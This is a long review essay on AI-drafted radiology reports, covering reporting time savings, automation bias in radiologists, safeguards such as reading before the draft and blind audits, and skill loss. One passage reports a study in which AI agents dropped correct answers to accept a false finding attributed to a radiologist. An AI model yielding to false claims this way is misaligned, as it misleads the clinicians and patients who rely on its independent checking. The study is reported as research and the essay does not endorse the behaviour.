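Harrison.ai claims a larger saving than most of these. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company reports that drafts cut reporting time by 49% (confidence interval 43% to 54%) in a pilot reader study. No journal has reviewed this claim, and the US Food and Drug Administration has not cleared the product for sale.

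### Why the savings differ

The reader studies look better than live use when time savings are given as percentages. The drafts in Hong's *Radiology* study saved 14 seconds out of 34 (41%), while those at Northwestern saved 29 seconds out of 189 (15%). Live reporting includes work that a draft does little to shorten, such as looking through the patient's history, so a larger saving in seconds can be a smaller percentage.

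The results also depend on what each study timed. At the Beijing hospitals, reading time was measured from loading the images to submitting the junior radiologist's version. The study of live text suggestions measured writing time. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported their own times, which fell from an average of 26.25 minutes to 13.13. The researchers call these findings preliminary. Sridharan's team also reported a 90.6% fall in turnaround time, from 876 to 82 minutes, but they measured from the start of the reporting session, so the fall mostly reflects time that studies spent in the queue and does not mean that patients received their results 13 hours sooner.

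The time saved can also depend on the share of normal studies. In Singapore, the median time fell by 90% for X-rays that the software classed as normal and by 43% for those with three or more findings. The systematic review describes a similar pattern for software that detects abnormalities but does not draft reports. In a study of 18,680 chest X-rays, such software cut reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found no abnormalities and made no significant difference when it found any. On those figures, a department would save about 1.8 seconds per X-ray if 80% of its X-rays were normal and about 0.5 seconds if 20% were.

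Drafts that include full sentences can reverse this pattern because abnormal studies require more writing. With live text suggestions, writing time for complex reports fell by 18%, more than twice the overall reduction.

Whether a draft saves time also depends on how often it needs correcting:

`time saved = time to write − time to check − (share needing correction × time to correct)`

Suppose writing a report takes 60 seconds, checking a draft takes 20 and correcting one takes another 50. If half the drafts need correcting, the average saving is 60 − 20 − 25, or 15 seconds per report. If 90% need correcting, using drafts takes an average of 5 seconds longer than writing from scratch. The number of words changed is only a rough guide to how long correction takes. At Northwestern, radiologists made a median of 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for chest X-rays and 63 for other X-rays,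 yet the team found no evidence that the time saved differed.

### Whether faster reading means less looking

The formula assumes that radiologists examine the images as carefully with a draft as without one. If they examine them less carefully, they will save more time, but partly by doing less of the work that catches errors.

In the study by Khoobi and colleagues, readers spent less than half as long looking at the X-ray with the AI-prefilled form as with free text. The four less experienced readers went from 28.4 to 8.8 seconds. The four more experienced ones went from 8.1 to 6.5, a difference that could be chance. Most of the fall came with the empty form, and the further fall with AI was not significant, so the form may have had more effect than the AI's suggestions. Khoobi and colleagues argue that forms improve efficiency by directing attention towards the image. This is true of the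 share of attention, because time spent looking at the report fell faster than time spent looking at the X-ray.

Readers looked less at the images without losing accuracy on the findings listed in the form. However, they tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to areas outside the heart and lungs, which the form did not ask about. The form also had no field for pneumothorax, so missing one at the top of the left lung, where the 58-year-old man in the earlier example had his, would not have lowered a reader's score.

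In Singapore, half of the X-rays classed as normal took 12 seconds or less from opening to final report, and a quarter took about 8 seconds or less. An experienced radiologist may be able to rule out the main abnormalities in that time, especially on an X-ray they had read a few weeks before. Without eye tracking or an independent check of the reports, the times don't show whether the radiologist read the image quickly but competently or just glanced at it and clicked. Finding out would require experiments in which some drafts are deliberately wrong.

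## Automation bias: how wrong drafts change what radiologists report

Researchers can test whether radiologists check AI output against the images by showing them deliberately wrong output. They usually sort the resulting errors into two kinds. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) traces this division to Mosier and colleagues. An omission error is missing something because the software missed it, and a commission error is accepting something false because the software asserted it. If a radiologist had signed the earlier draft for the 58-year-old man unchanged, leaving out the pneumothorax would have been an omission error, and putting the opacity in the wrong lung would have been a commission error. Knowable Magazine calls trust in an AI's false negatives "automation complacency", but under Mosier's division it is also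 automation bias.

### How a wrong draft could lead to a wrong report

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which predict different mistakes. One is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of an AI tool that assigns a breast lesion a low malignancy score. The radiologist had noticed slightly spiky edges, a warning sign of cancer, but dismisses the concern, and a biopsy later finds an invasive tumour. When radiologists review a drafted report, anchoring should pull the sizes, severities and diagnoses they report towards those in the draft, so it should mainly cause commission errors. Radiologists who form an opinion before seeing the draft should make far fewer of these errors.

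Reduced search means the radiologist stops looking too soon. In another of Conti and colleagues' examples, a radiologist in a busy screening session sees that the AI has marked nothing, signs quickly and misses a small mass. Reduced search should mainly cause omission errors, because the radiologist has no line to check when the draft leaves out a finding. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, make the same point about software that raises no alert. If radiologists are searching less, eye tracking should show it, especially in areas the draft does not mention.

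Deference under time pressure means accepting a sentence because checking it would take too long. It should lead to both kinds of error, more often when the worklist is long or a statement is laborious to verify. A radiologist can check "heart size is normal" in a second or two, but "all five nodules are unchanged" requires five pairs of measurements. Roy and colleagues cite research in which automation bias appeared even when people had only one task, and increased when checking was more complex. The bias can therefore occur without time pressure, though time pressure may make it worse.

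### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions for the first 10 mammograms, a training set, were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

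| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly on average, and the inexperienced radiologists two or three. Less experienced radiologists also followed suggestions that were too high to a greater degree, which in practice can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. On the researchers' measure of this bias, the inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2.

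These results show that a wrong suggestion can sway even an experienced radiologist, but they are weaker evidence of how often this would happen with AI drafts. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 30% of the test cases, and overall accuracy depends heavily on that rate. The inexperienced readers' accuracy across all 40 mammograms works out at about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong and readers had responded to them in the same way, it would have been about 77%.

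However, people tend to miss things they seldom encounter, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A radiologist who finds a serious mistake in one draft out of 50 may check less carefully than one who finds them in every third draft, so the experiment could understate the bias in practice as well as overstate it.

The experiment also had no readings without AI, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging notes. The 60-point difference therefore combines, in unknown proportions, the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20.

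Finally, the radiologists chose a single BI-RADS category instead of editing a report. A category is one visible answer to accept or reject, so the experiment is more like checking a drafted impression than searching for a finding the draft omits.

### When the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them again with commercial software from Lunit, which marks suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 women without cancer whose mammograms it had marked.

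For the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, despite their years of experience. This is equivalent to overlooking about four of the cancers without AI and eight or nine with it.

The eye-tracking results offer some evidence that readers searched less with AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that fixations on these cases were also slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. The conference abstract gives the same two durations for the false-positive cases, so it is unclear which group they describe.

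Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, concludes from this study that "the visual search itself contracted". But the rate of fixations fell by only about 6% while the miss rate doubled, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

The false-positive cases are harder to explain as readers simply following the software. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI, compared with 21% without it, even though the software had marked something in every case. Low scores may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram with three marks, none scoring above 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

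Alternatively, readers may simply have become less inclined to recall women in the second session, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. All of them used AI in that session, so the order of the readings could have contributed. Their results on the 26 cancers that the software found would help separate these explanations.

Reading habits can also change in live use. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports, based on information from radiologists and the vendor, that some radiologists first read all the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, which has a tab that presents them one after another for faster reading. They then switched to other software for the rest, partly because it made discussing suspicious cases with colleagues easier. These radiologists knew whether the AI had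 tagged an examination "normal" before they opened the images, though this does not show that they missed anything.

A narrower search can help when the software is right. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search. The same shift in attention would make a cancer in an unmarked area easier to miss.

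### Warnings from computer-aided detection

Radiologists had an earlier version of this problem with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Roy and colleagues cite research in which wrong CAD marks led readers to miss cancers they had identified correctly without it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises experiments by Kunar and colleagues in which accurate CAD reduced the number of rare targets people missed, but inaccurate CAD increased the number of cancers they missed.

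Results outside the laboratory were also disappointing. Fenton and colleagues, whom Roy and colleagues cite, compared mammography with and without CAD across a screening population. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it.

That comparison cannot separate automation bias from the effect of weak software, which could have lowered accuracy by marking too many harmless spots. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues argue that people usually blame the technology for CAD's failure and may have overlooked how radiologists responded to its marks. Better software would make fewer wrong marks, but radiologists could still respond the same way to those that remain.

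### False findings, order and persuasion

The same article describes an experiment relevant to anchoring, in which Pesapane and colleagues showed radiologists manipulated AI recommendations either before or after they had read the images. When radiologists saw the recommendations first, they followed wrong ones in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the images first, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

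Forming an opinion beforehand should have helped much more if seeing the answer first were the main problem. However, the two rates measure slightly different things. The AI-first rate may include readers who would have made the same mistake without AI, whereas the AI-second rate counts only those who had the right answer and gave it up. The AI-second rate is therefore clearer evidence that the software changed readers' minds.

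False findings can also lead to unnecessary follow-up. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial software that marks aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The software had marked at least one false aneurysm in half of the scans. False marks made the readers more likely to suspect an aneurysm, and the inexperienced readers also recommended more intensive follow-up.

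Drafts may be more persuasive than marks such as a coloured box on the image, because they come as finished sentences, sometimes with reasons, as in "Opacity in the right lower lobe, in keeping with pneumonia given the fever." AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a chest imaging study led by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital. In the study, better explanations from a language model made readers more likely to accept correct advice, but could also make them rely too much on incorrect advice. Song's team suggests that expertise may protect against a persuasive but wrong explanation.

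Radiologists can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. In the test of commercial chest X-ray software mentioned earlier, four of the five radiologists reported greater confidence with AI, according to EMJ, although accuracy did not improve. A radiologist who feels surer sees less reason to ask a colleague or look again, even when the draft is wrong.

### Whether the label matters

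Radiologists also follow wrong advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues tested whether the source makes a difference by giving clinicians advice written by humans and labelling some of it as coming from AI. Roy and colleagues report that inaccurate advice significantly lowered the clinicians' accuracy, whichever label it carried. This suggests that part of what researchers call automation bias is a general tendency to follow advice. Marking a draft "AI-generated" may therefore do little on its own to make radiologists check it properly.

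In breast screening, however, readers can be sceptical of AI and still have worse overall results when it reads first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

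The two findings may differ because the studies used different tasks. Gaube and colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only its label, while the screening study compared real AI opinions with real human ones. The AI and human opinions probably contained different kinds of mistakes. An AI's mistakes may sometimes be easier to recognise, for instance if it marks a skin fold that no radiologist would take for a tumour.

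Software can also accept a wrong finding. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents yes-or-no questions about medical images and then gave them a false finding. The most advanced model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an analysis tool. The two versions also differed in format and delivery, so the attribution may not explain the difference. A department that uses a language model to check signed reports should test whether the model simply agrees with the radiologist.

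### Why experience is a poor guide

Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that experience is protective, at least on average, but other results do not fit this pattern. Povyakalo and colleagues found that CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at distinguishing cancers from harmless findings, but sensitivity fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers. About nine readers who gain 1.6 points would offset one who loses 14.5, so an average over the whole group could suggest that CAD made no difference.

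Following weak software harms strong readers more than weak ones. A radiologist who would find 90% of cancers alone can only do worse by deferring to a program that finds 80%, while one who would find 70% could do better. But skill differs from years in practice, and neither determines how much a radiologist defers. Acosta and colleagues cite a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study by Yu, Moehring and colleagues, which found that AI's effect varied widely between radiologists.

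In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), both senior radiologists and residents rated the original reports above the AI reports, and the gap was wider among the seniors. The researchers suggest that experienced radiologists may be better at spotting AI errors. However, the readers were evaluating finished reports, which invites criticism, rather than trying to finish a worklist.

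Learning about AI does not reliably remove the bias either. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a trial in which a language model's erroneous advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. In Hong's *JACR* study, radiologists accepted a growing share of drafts unedited as they used the AI. Radiology Business reports that the researchers want future studies to examine how greater confidence in AI affects diagnostic performance.

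Personality is no better established as a predictor. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students look for arthritis on 50 knee X-rays with and without an imperfect AI. When they replaced the public dataset's answers with those of a panel of three readers, a different personality trait became the strongest predictor of accuracy, with an effect in the opposite direction. The students had no medical training, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists, but it is a reason to be wary of any claim that a questionnaire can identify who will over-rely on drafts.

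### Planted errors in full drafts

Almost all of this evidence comes from marks, scores and categories. Very few experiments plant errors in full drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports, even though drafting software is already in clinical use. The closest to this design is the chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues, described earlier, in which half the drafts contained planted errors, including false findings and omissions.

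Acosta and colleagues also compared the signed reports that began as flawed drafts with those written from a normal template, and found no significant difference in errors. This is mildly reassuring, but only about 15 signed reports began as flawed drafts. A comparison this small would probably not have shown a difference even if the planted errors had doubled the rate of significant errors in those reports.

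The pilot's published results also omit the most useful number, the share of planted errors that survived in the signed reports, even though an independent radiologist counted the errors in each one. The results do not separate planted omissions from planted false findings, which the software may have affected differently. It highlighted every abnormal statement in a draft, true or false, which directs attention to false findings but not to omissions. All three readers reported that drafting with AI took less mental effort. Less typing would be a welcome explanation, but they may also have searched the images less, which would be worrying.

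*RadMatch* used planted errors for a different purpose, to test scores for AI reports. Its radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, but only 4.2 in reports with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they logged only three. This suggests that radiologists notice many mistakes and raise few false alarms when their whole task is to find mistakes. The most important difference from routine work is that a radiologist working through a list of patients may have no particular reason to suspect the next draft.

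Some live studies may have recorded the same problem without planting errors in the drafts. The extra pneumonia diagnoses in Bai and colleagues' randomised trial could be commission errors, if the drafts included pneumonia too often and the residents accepted it, but the trial could not show how many were wrong.

### When drafts reduce missed findings

Drafts can cause omission errors and still reduce the total number of missed findings. A simple model shows when this happens:

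`final miss rate = m × c1 + (1 − m) × c0`

Here m is the share of real findings that the draft omits. When the draft omits a finding, the radiologist misses it with probability c1. When the draft mentions a finding, the radiologist misses it with probability c0, for example by wrongly deleting it.

Suppose the draft omits 10% of findings, radiologists miss 2% of those it mentions, and radiologists without drafts miss 8% of all findings. Drafts then reduce missed findings only if:

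`0.10 × c1 + 0.90 × 0.02 < 0.08, so c1 < 0.62`

Suppose radiologists working alone miss 80 of 1,000 findings, and with drafts they miss 18 of the 900 that the draft mentions. They could then miss up to 61 of the 100 omitted findings and still miss fewer findings than they would alone. Drafts can therefore have a net benefit even if automation bias is fairly strong.

The limit falls quickly as drafts get worse:

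| Share of findings the draft omits (m) | Drafts reduce missed findings if c1 is below |
|---|---|
| 5% | No limit |
| 10% | 62% |
| 15% | 42% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% |

At an omission rate of 5%, drafts would help even if radiologists missed every omitted finding. At a rate of 30%, they would help only if radiologists found almost four in five of the omitted findings on their own.

Published error rates do not give m directly, because researchers usually count flawed reports rather than missed findings. In the MAIRA-X study, 12.7% of 600 AI reports, or about 76, lacked at least one finding. Assuming each of those lacked only one, m would be about 8% if the images contained 900 findings in total and 19% if they contained 400. According to the table above, that difference could determine whether the drafts help.

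The closest measured figure for c1 is 61%, the share of cancers missed by the AI that Taib and colleagues' readers also missed. In the example with m at 10%, this would give a final miss rate of 7.9%, almost exactly the same as without drafts. The figure comes from marks on a set of mammograms chosen to be difficult, so it can't be used as c1 for chest X-ray reporting, but it does show that values close to the limit are plausible.

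The findings a draft omits are also likely to be harder than average. Both the software and the radiologist are more likely to miss a faint nodule behind the heart than a large effusion. Radiologists working without drafts might therefore miss 35% of the omitted findings and 5% of the others, which still averages 8%. If they miss 50% of the omitted findings when they have a draft, the draft accounts for only 15 of those 50 percentage points. A high c1 therefore doesn't prove bias by itself. To measure the bias, researchers need readings of the same images without drafts.

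Difficulty also affects planted-error experiments. If researchers delete findings from drafts at random, most of the deleted findings will be easier to spot than those that real software omits. Radiologists will notice more of them, so the experiment will underestimate c1.

Improving the software may also help less than the model suggests, because m and c1 may not be independent. Suppose an update halves the omission rate from 10% to 5%, and radiologists, finding fewer mistakes, trust the drafts more, so that c1 doubles from 40% to 80%. The final miss rate barely changes, from 5.8% to 5.9%. No one has shown that this happens with AI drafts, but the possibility is a reason to retest radiologists, not just the new software, after a major update.

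### Fewer errors overall, more for some patients

A reasonable objection is that automation bias does not matter if AI reduces the total number of errors. The best evidence for this objection is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez considers the benefit demonstrated in this setting but the evidence of harm preliminary, because it comes from single studies, simulations or designs that cannot rule out other causes.

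Smaller studies of radiologists in training have also found gains. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten residents rate mammograms first without AI and four weeks later with it. Sensitivity for suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against an expert consensus. The residents could see their original ratings the second time, and no group reread the images without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from rereading the images.

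A department should not reject AI drafts just because some radiologists will follow wrong ones. Radiologists make mistakes without software too, and a rule that allowed no new kind of error could leave more patients with missed diagnoses. But the result of the MASAI trial does not carry over to drafted reports, because MASAI tested a different way of working. The software sorted mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk ones. Conti and colleagues explain that readers also looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks before seeing them. A radiologist who opens a study with a draft already on the screen does not get that independent look.

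An average can also conceal harm to a particular group. Using the harder omitted findings from the model, the results for 1,000 findings would be:

| | Findings | Missed without drafts | Missed with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits the finding | 100 | 35 | 50 |
| The draft mentions the finding | 900 | 45 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 68 |

Drafts raise overall sensitivity from 92.0% to 93.2% but lower sensitivity for the findings they omit from 65% to 50%. A study that reported only overall sensitivity would leave out this drop and make drafts look safe. Drafts prevent 27 misses but cause radiologists to miss 15 abnormalities they would have found without the software. If each new miss does more than 1.8 times as much harm as each prevented miss would have done, the drafts do more harm than good. That could happen if the software is good at detecting minor findings, such as old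 rib fractures, but poor at detecting dangerous ones, such as misplaced tubes.

The table also leaves out commission errors. If the drafts contained 50 invented findings and radiologists accepted a third of them, about 17 false findings would reach the signed reports. Some would be harmless, but others could lead to further scans or treatment. A count of missed findings would not include them, so researchers have to report them separately.

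A study may need to be much larger to detect the harm than to detect the average benefit. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in sensitivity from 65% to 50%, researchers would need about 170 findings that the drafts omit, read with the drafts, and another 170 such findings read without them. If drafts omit 10% of findings, each group would need images containing about 1,700 findings in total. Researchers could use fewer images if they deliberately removed findings from the drafts, provided those findings were as hard to detect as the ones drafts omit on their own.

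Such a study also needs a reference that does not depend on the draft. If researchers use signed reports as the correct answer, a finding that both the draft and the radiologist missed will not count as an error. Baltay and colleagues showed that the choice of reference can change the measured benefit of AI. AI raised their students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the dataset's original answers. But the panel judged 23 of the 50 X-rays too uncertain to classify, and on the remaining 27 the improvement was smaller, from 78.4% to 80.8%, and could have been due to chance.

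## Safeguards against over-reliance and monitoring in use

A department can try to prevent over-reliance by changing how it displays drafts and trains radiologists, and it can audit signed reports to check whether these changes worked. Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards, mostly with AI marks and scores rather than full drafts.

### Reading the images before the draft appears

If the software hides its draft until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, the draft cannot shape that opinion. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* calls this second-reader use and notes that many approved AI products work this way. In concurrent use, the radiologist can see the AI output while reading.

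*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing AI output to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI output together with the images, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The table gives their final answers. The accuracy figures cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

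| | AI output shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading first reduced the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong. On these figures, it cost 2 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was right and gained 4 when the AI was wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, reading first improves overall accuracy only if:

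`4 × e > 2 × (1 − e), so e > 1/3`

This threshold is very rough because the differences are about as large as their margins of error. It also counts every finding equally, although a missed pneumothorax matters more than a missed old fracture. For findings that needed immediate care, it made little difference whether radiologists saw the AI's output at once or answered first. They reported 67% of the findings the AI flagged in the first case and 65% in the second. For less urgent findings, the shares were 76% and 65%.

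The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, readers gave up a correct first impression about a third of the time. However, the tasks differed, since Pesapane's readers chose a single category and the wrong advice was only one category away from the AI's original output. Together, the two studies support reading first less strongly than the theory of anchoring would suggest.

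The added reading time is also uncertain. Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a moderate delay could have gone unnoticed. Bernstein, who studied how mock jurors judge radiologists who use AI, told AJMC (2026) that interpreting images twice will increase reading time. When AI drafts a full report, a radiologist who dictates complete findings before seeing it has already done much of the work the draft was meant to save. A one-line note, such as "left pneumothorax, right lower opacity", would take less time but may not protect as well against over-reliance.

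### The Royal College's rules on timing and trainees

The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft requires AI analysis to be complete and available in the PACS before anyone starts to interpret the images. This is in tension with another provision, which asks departments to let trainees form their own interpretation before they see any AI output, and ideally to have systems that can hide or disable AI for a trainee's first review.

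A department can satisfy both if the AI output is ready but hidden. The College favours marks on a separate layer that the viewer can switch off. Hiding the marks is not enough, because the College also wants the reporting worklist to show the abnormalities the AI has found, and a trainee who opens a study labelled "lung nodule" already knows what to look for. An AI draft in the report form gives away even more. For an independent first reading, the department would have to hide the worklist label, the marks and the draft.

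The provision on hiding AI output applies only to trainees because it is meant to protect their education. However, the experienced readers in the study by Taib and colleagues also missed more cancers when the AI had missed them, so specialists have reason to want the same option.

Having the AI analysis ready early lets the department move urgent studies up the worklist and saves radiologists from reopening finished reports when a late result arrives. If a radiologist does report before the AI has finished, the College advises an independent reassessment and warns of anchoring bias. This is a concern because radiologists in the veterinary study seldom revised an answer they had already recorded. A department could use AI to set a study's priority without displaying the suspected finding, though even a high priority would suggest to the radiologist that something is wrong.

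### Showing confidence and image regions

A confidence score is meant to help radiologists decide which statements need the most checking. In the veterinary study, the AI showed a score for every finding and added a red flag at 60% or above. The flag raised the chance of reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, and by 11 points among those who answered first. A finding scored at 61% is barely more likely to be present than one at 59%, so radiologists were responding to the flag as well as the score. A sentence in a draft may have a similar effect, because it asserts the finding whatever score appears beside it.

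Warnings about reliability may do little to prevent over-reliance. Elnaeem cites research in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. In the study by Cîrlig and colleagues, residents who changed their confidence but not their BI-RADS category mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgment.

The evidence is better for showing where on the image the AI found something. In Pesapane's experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with recommendations and heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps cut the rate at which readers followed wrong advice from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced readers benefited most.

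All six readers used the heatmaps last, at least a month after the previous session, so practice could explain part of the improvement. The reduction in the odds of following wrong advice when the AI came first was 44% in the researchers' statistical model, but about 62% when calculated from the raw counts. The result is encouraging, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Written explanations can have the opposite effect. Song's team found that better explanations from a language model could make readers rely too much on incorrect advice. The difference may arise because a radiologist can compare a highlighted region with the image, whereas a written explanation only adds more fluent text that they may believe. Linking each sentence of a draft to an image region could therefore help radiologists reject false findings, but it would not help them catch omissions, because a missing sentence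 cannot be linked to a region.

### Plausible but untested safeguards

Software can highlight sentences that need checking, but most of its warnings may be wrong. The three-pass system tested by Kim and colleagues flagged 88 of 1,000 reports for human review. Only about 12 to 14 of those contained a confirmed error, so roughly six in seven warnings were false. The study measured how well the software found errors but did not test whether its warnings improved radiologists' reports. Highlighting could make reports worse if radiologists assume that unmarked sentences are correct.

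A department could plant a false statement in an occasional draft and see whether the radiologist removes it. This measures checking directly and should keep radiologists alert by making errors less rare. At one planted error a day, a radiologist who catches 16 of 20 in a month could still have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, which is too wide a range to judge one person by. The software must block the signature until someone has removed the planted error, because one that slips through could harm a patient. Using old cases outside clinical work is safer, though radiologists may check more carefully when they know it is an exercise.

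All the physicians in the trial that Sánchez reviewed had received general teaching about AI, but it did not fully protect them from over-reliance. Because every physician had received it, the trial does not show whether the teaching helped. Training can also cover a specific product's known weaknesses. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software that cannot detect nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. The College recommends that radiologists practise overriding wrong results in a simulation. This takes staff time, and a software update can make the training out of date.

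Limiting workload can protect the time radiologists need to check drafts, which a department may otherwise use to assign more studies. At Northwestern's average reporting times, a radiologist who did nothing else for eight hours would finish about 152 reports without drafts and 180 with them. If the department expects 180, no extra time remains for checking. If it keeps the target at 152, each radiologist gains about 75 minutes a day, but the department doesn't get the increase in reports that is often its reason for buying the software.

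### Loss of skill

Safeguards that depend on the radiologist's own judgement will weaken if that judgement deteriorates. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors began routinely using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Afterwards, the share of procedures without AI in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

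The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some of the fall. Sánchez describes the finding as a signal that needs further research. Patients may still benefit overall, since AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in a randomised trial. The lost skill would matter most when the software is unavailable or misses something.

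*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists skill erosion among the main risks and calls for explicit countermeasures, especially for trainees, although the evidence above does not show that AI drafts erode radiologists' skills. Trainees who always start from a draft might never fully acquire the skills that specialists risk losing, and they would get less practice in describing findings and deciding what belongs in the impression.

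Departments could schedule regular sessions without drafts for both groups and compare the results over time. The sessions would preserve some practice and reveal any decline, although no one has established how many would be enough.

### What a rising acceptance rate means

The American College of Radiology's practice parameter suggests tracking how often radiologists override or modify AI output, to identify people who need more training and models that perform poorly. Reporting software can record this automatically, but the numbers are hard to interpret. *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, Hong's *JACR* study, found that acceptance rose and reading times fell, which could mean that the radiologists became more efficient or less careful.

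Suppose 10% of drafts contain a significant error and radiologists correct 80% of those errors. For simplicity, assume they change nothing else. Six months later, the acceptance rate has risen from 92% to 96%. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | At the start | Better drafts | Less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a significant error | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of those errors corrected | 80% | 80% | 40% |
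| Drafts accepted unchanged | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Signed reports with a significant error | 2% | 1% | 6% |

Edit logs cannot show whether a radiologist missed errors in an AI draft, but a blind reread can. A second radiologist reads the images without seeing the draft or the signed report, and an adjudicator then compares this reading with the signed report without knowing which is which. The department should choose reports at random and include unedited ones, because any errors the radiologist failed to notice will still be in them.

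The rereader must not see the original report because it could influence the second reading too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers saw the first reader's marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. This design suits a study of how readers react to marks, but not an independent audit. Even a blinded rereader can miss the same faint nodule as the first radiologist. Later scans, biopsies and patient outcomes will reveal some of these shared errors.

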